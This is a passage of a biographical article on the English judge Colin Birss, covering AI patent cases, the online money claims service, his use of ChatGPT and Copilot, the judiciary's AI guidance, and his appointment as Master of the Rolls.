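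The Supreme Court rejected the Aerotel test and overturned Birss's result. The company's claims passed what the justices called a "very low hurdle", because a neural network can run only on some kind of hardware. The decision was hardly a criticism of how Birss had applied the test, since earlier Court of Appeal decisions bound him to use it and the parties had argued the case on that basis until it reached the Supreme Court.

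The company still did not get its patent. The justices sent the application back to the Patent Office for an "intermediate step", new to British law, in which the examiner sets aside any feature that does not contribute to the technical character of the invention. Only the remaining features can show that the invention is new and not obvious. GJE reports that an examiner found no inventive step in May 2026, and according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, the office refused the application again on 1 October. In World IP Review's *UKIPO's veto of Emotional Perception patent is 'not good for the economy'* (2026), the company's counsel accused the office of "archaic thinking".

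The application therefore passed the exclusion because it involved hardware, but then failed because its important part was disregarded. Birss had criticised European decisions for this pattern when he argued Aerotel.

### Inventions without an inventor

Birss gave his own views on AI and patents in the December 2024 speech to a life sciences patent conference in London. He would not discuss Emotional Perception, which might still have gone to the Supreme Court, but he spoke more openly about the consequences of Thaler.

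Birss was sceptical of some lawyers' view that there would be few difficulties because a human is always involved somewhere. In 2023, while in Berkeley for a World Intellectual Property Organization meeting, he had watched a demonstration of a laboratory that used AI and robots to make and test new materials automatically. He found it hard to see which human could credibly claim to have invented any material it produced. The same problem could arise in a laboratory developing drugs.

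Optimists can reasonably reply that somebody sets up the machine and chooses its task. Thaler had done that with DABUS, and Marcus Smith thought Thaler could perhaps have claimed to be the inventor himself. But Thaler refused to do so, so the case did not settle how much human involvement is enough. Birss remarked that laboratory managers have often been named as inventors out of politeness, which used to be harmless. If the manager is now the only human named as an inventor, the patent may depend on whether he invented anything.

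He also considered how much an applicant must disclose. A patent has to explain the invention well enough for others to reproduce it. With an AI system that controls drug doses, for example, they might need the training data. "Remember the bugs", Birss said, referring to a similar problem patent lawyers had faced with bacteria and cell lines, which others may not be able to recreate from a written description. Under the Budapest Treaty, inventors can deposit a sample with a recognised institution instead. Birss asked whether AI needed a similar system for data or even algorithms. He did not discuss the difficulties, one of which is that the training data for a drug-dosing system might well include patients' medical records.

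Another worry was that AI might publish an almost endless list of possible inventions, so that nothing would ever be new again. Birss found it hard to worry about this without seeing an example. Drug patents already contain general chemical formulas that cover enormous numbers of compounds, and the courts have coped when a useful compound turns out to fall within an old formula.

He discussed obviousness at greater length. The legal test is what would have been obvious to an imaginary skilled person, and in Thaler he had pointed out that this person has attributes no real human could have. He saw no difficulty in principle with giving the skilled person an AI system to use. It might be hard to prove what such a system would have come up with on a particular date, but that was a problem of evidence rather than a fault in the law.

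Birss answered the fear that AI would make every invention obvious by saying that if this were true, "then how marvellous!" The world could expect a flood of new drugs within six months, and in December 2024 he saw no sign of one. He took more seriously the possibility that AI might make a medicine technically obvious in 2024 even though no company had a commercial reason to develop it until 2030. A patent application made in 2030 would then fail, leaving the company without protection for its spending on development. If that happened, Birss said, the patent system might need re-examining as an incentive to invest in innovation.

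## Running the civil courts and bringing in AI, to December 2026

While hearing these patent cases, Birss also helped run the civil courts. He had sat on the Civil Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for civil cases, since 2014, according to New Law Journal's *Birss becomes second in command* (2020). In his High Court years he also chaired the Judicial Digital Steering Committee, as The Sedona Conference's *The Hon. Mr. Justice Colin Birss* notes, and the rule committee's subcommittee on a planned online court for money claims.

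In 2017 he told the rule committee that preparing the pilot had been "difficult" but that it would start on time. The Law Gazette reported that the new rules used simpler language to suit people without a lawyer. A year later, HM Courts and Tribunals Service, the agency that runs the courts, was about to open the service to the public. Legal Futures (2018) reported that he told the committee the launch "may have been oversold", and that the judiciary threatened to withdraw if the agency made any more false claims about the project.

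In January 2021 he became Deputy Head of Civil Justice as well as an appeal judge. The Deputy Head helps the Master of the Rolls lead the civil judges of the County Court and sits on the rule committee and the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body. The post normally lasts three years, but Birss held it for nearly five.

### An algorithm in the rules

The online service opened to the public in March 2018 for claims of up to £10,000, according to *Practice Direction update 111*. In *Future Visions of Justice*, a lecture at King's College London, Birss (2024) used one small part of the service to argue that English justice already relied on algorithms. When a defendant admits owing money but needs time to pay, they fill in a form about their income and spending, and the court sets the instalments. In the paper system, court staff applied a formula and had no discretion to depart from it. Nobody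 had published the formula clearly, though it was not exactly secret, and different parts of the court system were accidentally using two slightly different versions.

The rule committee had to choose one version of the calculation before a computer could do it, and then attached that version to the rules, where anyone could read it. The Ministry of Justice's *Explanation of the Affordability Calculator in Online Civil Money Claims* gives the method. If the claimant rejects the defendant's repayment plan, the service adds up the defendant's monthly income, any business turnover and a figure for money in the bank, then subtracts debts and regular commitments such as mortgage payments. Someone with £1,600 coming in and £1,450 of these outgoings would have a disposable income of £150 a month. Anyone unhappy with the resulting order can ask a judge to reconsider it, and the judge can reach a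 different answer.

Birss said that automation had made the system more transparent and that he knew of no difficulties with it. He accepted that this was simple arithmetic. Court staff had already been applying it mechanically, so the computer took away no one's discretion. But when he talked about AI later that year, he returned to the same arrangement of a machine first and a judge afterwards.

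Both sides in a civil claim have to complete a questionnaire about how the case should proceed. In the paper system, the questionnaires were routinely late, and court staff spent their time chasing them. The online system improves on this by not accepting a defence until the defendant has filled in the questionnaire.

### A common thread for court data

In 2022 Parliament created an Online Procedure Rule Committee to cover civil, family and tribunal cases. Birss thought it would keep programmers from governing digital justice in practice, according to Legal Futures' *Online rule committee will be catalyst for digital justice, says Birss* (2022). The plan then was a single online entry point for everyone with a dispute.

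By November 2023 Birss preferred a less centralised approach. In a lecture to competition lawyers, *Is a focus on data the way to improve access to justice* (Birss, 2023), he proposed that the committee specify common data standards and leave others to build the websites.

He began with the Victorian engineer Joseph Whitworth. Before Whitworth, each nut and bolt was a unique matching pair. In 1841 Whitworth published a standard screw thread, with a 55-degree angle, so that nuts and bolts from different makers would fit together. Internet protocols later allowed separate computer networks to exchange data, and the GSM standard did much the same for mobile phones. Birss, who knew the phone standards well from his patent cases, drew the lesson for the courts that phones from Nokia, Apple and Samsung work together even though no government built the system.

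His main example was a person who is injured in an accident, loses their job, falls behind with the rent and has trouble at home. The law treats these as four problems, which may belong in different courts and tribunals. The person might go first to the Housing Ombudsman, who handles tenants' complaints. With a common standard and the person's consent, the ombudsman's computer could send the relevant details to ACAS, the conciliation service that people must approach before bringing an employment claim. If conciliation failed, the same data could start a case at the tribunal, so the person would not have to repeat their story at each stage.

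The 2022 Act gives the committee power to make rules for transferring data from online dispute services to the courts. The courts' newer systems for civil, family and tribunal cases already share one database. Birss thought other organisations could adopt the standard when they next updated their systems, and did not want to make them rebuild those systems at once.

This would make the scheme cheap for the government, but the comparison with phones is weaker here. A phone that cannot connect to a network is almost worthless, so manufacturers had a strong reason to adopt the standard. An advice charity can keep helping tenants without adopting the standard, and may have more urgent uses for its money. According to *Seven key insights* (Lee, 2025), Birss said in June 2025 that the committee was still working on data standards.

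### One paragraph from ChatGPT

On 14 September 2023, Birss told a Law Society conference that he had used ChatGPT in a judgment. Ashfords' *Lord Justice of Appeal uses ChatGPT and put it in his judgment* (2023) quoted his account the same day. He had asked ChatGPT to summarise an area of law he was writing about, and he put the paragraph it produced in his judgment. "It's there and it's jolly useful", he said.

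He thought this was safe because he already knew the answer and had been about to write a paragraph saying the same thing, so he could tell whether ChatGPT's version was acceptable. He also took full personal responsibility for it. He said ChatGPT summarised the law and had no part in deciding who won.

New Law Journal's *AI enthusiast Birss at the helm* (2025) calls him the first UK judge to admit using ChatGPT to write part of a judgment. Managing IP's *IP judge's ChatGPT use was jolly good … for now* reported that one legal blogger was "very disturbed" and objected that a person's case is not an experiment, and that an academic complained that ChatGPT had invented books in his name. The article still defended Birss, arguing that a judge who knew the law would presumably have caught any errors. Birss had not said which judgment it was. The magazine looked through his recent decision in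 an earlier stage of Optis v Apple and found nothing unusual.

Emma Haywood, a technology solicitor writing in the Law Gazette, considered Birss's use of AI a good early model of responsible use. She was much more worried about a Dutch court that had used ChatGPT to help settle disputed facts, including the average lifespan of solar panels. But she thought Birss should have disclosed his use in the judgment. This is the hardest criticism to answer, because the parties had no way of knowing there was anything to check. His knowledge of the law protected them only from mistakes he would recognise.

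### Lead judge for AI

Birss became the judiciary's lead judge for AI in 2023, and that December the judiciary issued its first guidance on the subject. It replaced the guidance in April 2025 and again in October, which UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) took as a sign of how fast AI was developing. In a speech to City of London solicitors, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *Legal professional privilege in the Age of AI* (2026), Birss reduced the guidance to three rules:

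1. Judges may use AI, and each judge decides whether to do so.
2. Judges take full personal responsibility for whatever goes out in their name.
3. Judges should use only systems that they are sure are secure.

The third rule was a response to public chatbots. Entering court data into one could break data protection law, and the system might learn from the data. By April 2026 the judiciary had two systems it considered secure. One was a version of Microsoft Copilot, available to every judge in England and Wales, and the other was developed in-house with the courts service and the Ministry of Justice.

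Judges were using AI to help anonymise judgments, particularly in family cases. Some found that it flagged combinations of details that might together identify someone, as well as names and other obvious identifiers. The judiciary was also looking at using AI to transcribe hearings.

When Birss finishes a judgment, he asks Copilot to find any internal inconsistencies. He does not always agree with its suggestions, but they have led him to clarify the wording of draft judgments. According to Law360's *AI Makes My Judgments Better, Justice Birss Says* (2026), he distinguished this from having AI judge the case, and said he knew of no judge who used it to write whole judgments. The check is limited because a judgment can be consistent and still get the law wrong.

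That autumn he told a conference of legal regulators that the process could be "quite annoying". *Birss eyes page limit for litigants in person to state their case* (Rose, 2026) also reports his answer to the argument that lawyers should not use AI because they cannot trust it. Birss does not trust it either, but he thinks people can use something without trusting it, though "you have to remember that you're not trusting it". Remembering is easy enough when AI summarises a document the user has just read, but harder when the tool has been right the last fifty times.

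Birss would also like every judge to receive a short AI summary of each new case. Court of Appeal judges already get summaries from judicial assistants, young lawyers who work there for a year, but the system cannot afford assistants for the district and circuit judges who hear most cases. In his 2024 lecture he argued that the summaries need not be perfect. He compared them to speech on a digital phone call, which loses many of its higher frequencies but remains understandable. By the end of the hearing, the judge will have heard both sides and will no longer need the summary. This argument depends on judges being able to correct a mistaken first impression. In the same lecture Birss said judges have to guard against confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already thinks.

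### Could a machine decide a case?

Birss said in March 2024 that he could not imagine a legal system without people as its central decision makers. But he thought it was usually a mistake to argue that machines would never be able to do a particular task. He thought the better argument for human judges was that the law depends on public trust.

Birss went further in the December 2024 speech to patent lawyers, saying that AI might one day absorb far more material than a human judge and make better decisions in some cases. He thought it was nowhere near that yet, but he would not bet against it. Society would then have to decide, on ethical and human rights grounds, which decisions to leave to people. He suggested these might include decisions about children and criminal guilt. AI might decide large numbers of small money claims first, with a right of appeal to a human judge.

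The proposal resembles the repayment formula but would use a machine for a much harder task. The formula calculates what someone who admits a debt can afford to pay, whereas a judge in a small claim may have to decide which of two people to believe.

Birss also asked whether people would tolerate one AI making a decision and a second AI writing convincing reasons for it, but he left the question open. The obvious objection is that those reasons might not be why the first AI made the decision.

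By autumn 2026 he was putting more emphasis on the limits on AI. He told the regulators that if AI ever made decisions in place of judges, this would need "some proper legislative basis". On 9 October the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which commits it to using AI to "support but not replace judicial decision-making". Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that Birss issued the statement as lead judge for AI. Judges must review, verify and approve every AI output they use. They may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have web access switched off. These conditions would rule out the public version of ChatGPT, which Birss had apparently used in 2023.

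The position statement is compatible with Birss's speculation in December 2024, because it covers the tools judges use now and he was talking about the future. But AI could not take over small claims in the way he imagined if a judge had to approve every result. For that to happen, the judiciary would have to change its policy and, in Birss's view, Parliament would have to legislate.

Sir Geoffrey Vos, Birss's predecessor as Master of the Rolls, was less guarded, saying in April 2026 that economics made it inevitable that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He expected programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as human judges, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Routine judicial decision-making "will be informed or directed by machines"*.

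Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court justice, thinks that AI should not replace human judges even if it is reliable. He accepts that it can help judges work through large amounts of material. But Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges* reports his view that judging depends partly on moral and emotional response and that AI cannot empathise with people. He also argues that people will accept an adverse decision less readily if it seems to come from a machine.

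The empathy argument is strongest in the family and criminal cases that Birss also suggested keeping for human judges. It matters less in a dispute over a £300 invoice, where both sides might prefer a quick answer with the option of an appeal. Sumption's claim about public acceptance is harder to dismiss, because Birss bases the case for human judges on public trust. A pilot could test the claim by measuring how often losing parties appealed and whether they thought the process was fair.

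### Chatbots and litigants in person

Litigants in person have started using AI before the courts have settled these questions, and Birss has generally been sympathetic. In his 2024 lecture he described a small test by Margaret Hagan of Stanford University, in which ordinary people looked for help with a legal problem. They got accurate advice about 40% of the time with Google and 60% to 65% with ChatGPT. Birss warned against reading too much into the figures, which came from 2023 chatbots, but he thought even imperfect free advice could be a significant improvement.

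This is in tension with his advice to professionals. In June 2025 he told expert witnesses that AI was an unsafe way to answer a question if they could not recognise the correct answer. Most litigants in person are in that position. But they have fewer alternatives than a judge or an expert, who can look the answer up elsewhere. Birss told the regulators that many people using chatbots "would never see a real lawyer".

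In April 2026 Birss asked ChatGPT whether he could sue a builder who had broken his window while fixing his kitchen. It replied that he potentially could, explained the law and the small claims process, and offered to be more precise if he gave more details. Birss observed that a client might have had the same conversation with a solicitor. That conversation would be privileged, so the builder could not insist on seeing it. A conversation with a chatbot may not be privileged, because the courts have limited this privilege to conversations with legal professionals, and public chatbots do not appear to be confidential. Birss took no position on whether the law should change.

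He has found that, quite often, litigants who use AI present their cases more clearly than he would have expected in the past. But some of their filings are very long. Mr Justice Mellor, speaking alongside him in May 2026, said that Craig Wright, whose claim to have created bitcoin Mellor had rejected, filed 900 pages of grounds for appeal, many of them citing invented cases. Another litigant's skeleton argument, which is supposed to be an outline, ran to 300 pages.

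Birss wants to limit litigants in person to perhaps five pages for explaining their case, with as many exhibits as they like. The Supreme Court and Court of Appeal already have page limits, and he questioned why the lower courts generally have none. "I propose to do it", he told the regulators. The limit would save judges time, and litigants can easily shorten a draft with a chatbot. But a five-page document can still include an invented case, and litigants might move the excess into the exhibits.

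Birss supports the Civil Justice Council's approach to lawyers' use of AI. The council wants more openness about AI in expert evidence, but sees no need for lawyers to disclose its use in other court documents if they take professional responsibility for the contents. Birss relied on the same idea of personal responsibility in 2023 when he defended his own use of ChatGPT.

### Chancellor and Master of the Rolls

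Birss became Chancellor of the High Court in November 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *New Chancellor of the High Court, Lord Justice Birss, sworn in* describes the Chancellor as head of the Chancery Division, with day-to-day responsibility for the Business and Property Courts. On 1 October 2026 a new Business and Property Division replaced the Chancery Division, and Birss became its president. He held that post for a month, then succeeded Vos as Master of the Rolls on 1 November.

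The Master of the Rolls organises the work of the Court of Appeal's civil judges and presides over its most serious and complex civil cases. As Head of Civil Justice, he also oversees the judges in about 140 county courts. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Sir Colin Birss appointed Master of the Rolls* adds that he chairs the Civil Procedure Rule Committee and the Civil Justice Council, and may chair the Online Procedure Rule Committee. The office takes its name from the parchment rolls his predecessors looked after, and he still chairs the Advisory Council on Public Records.

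Birss can pursue both the page limit and the data standards directly through these committees, although ministers must approve changes to the rules. He has said that as Master of the Rolls he wants to consider how to keep civil justice accessible to individuals and small businesses.

He also remains lead judge for AI. *New master of the rolls to give Glasgow lecture on AI*, in Scottish Legal News, announced that he would speak on "AI and Legal Reasoning" at the University of Glasgow on 20 November 2026. No published text of the lecture was available by 5 December.
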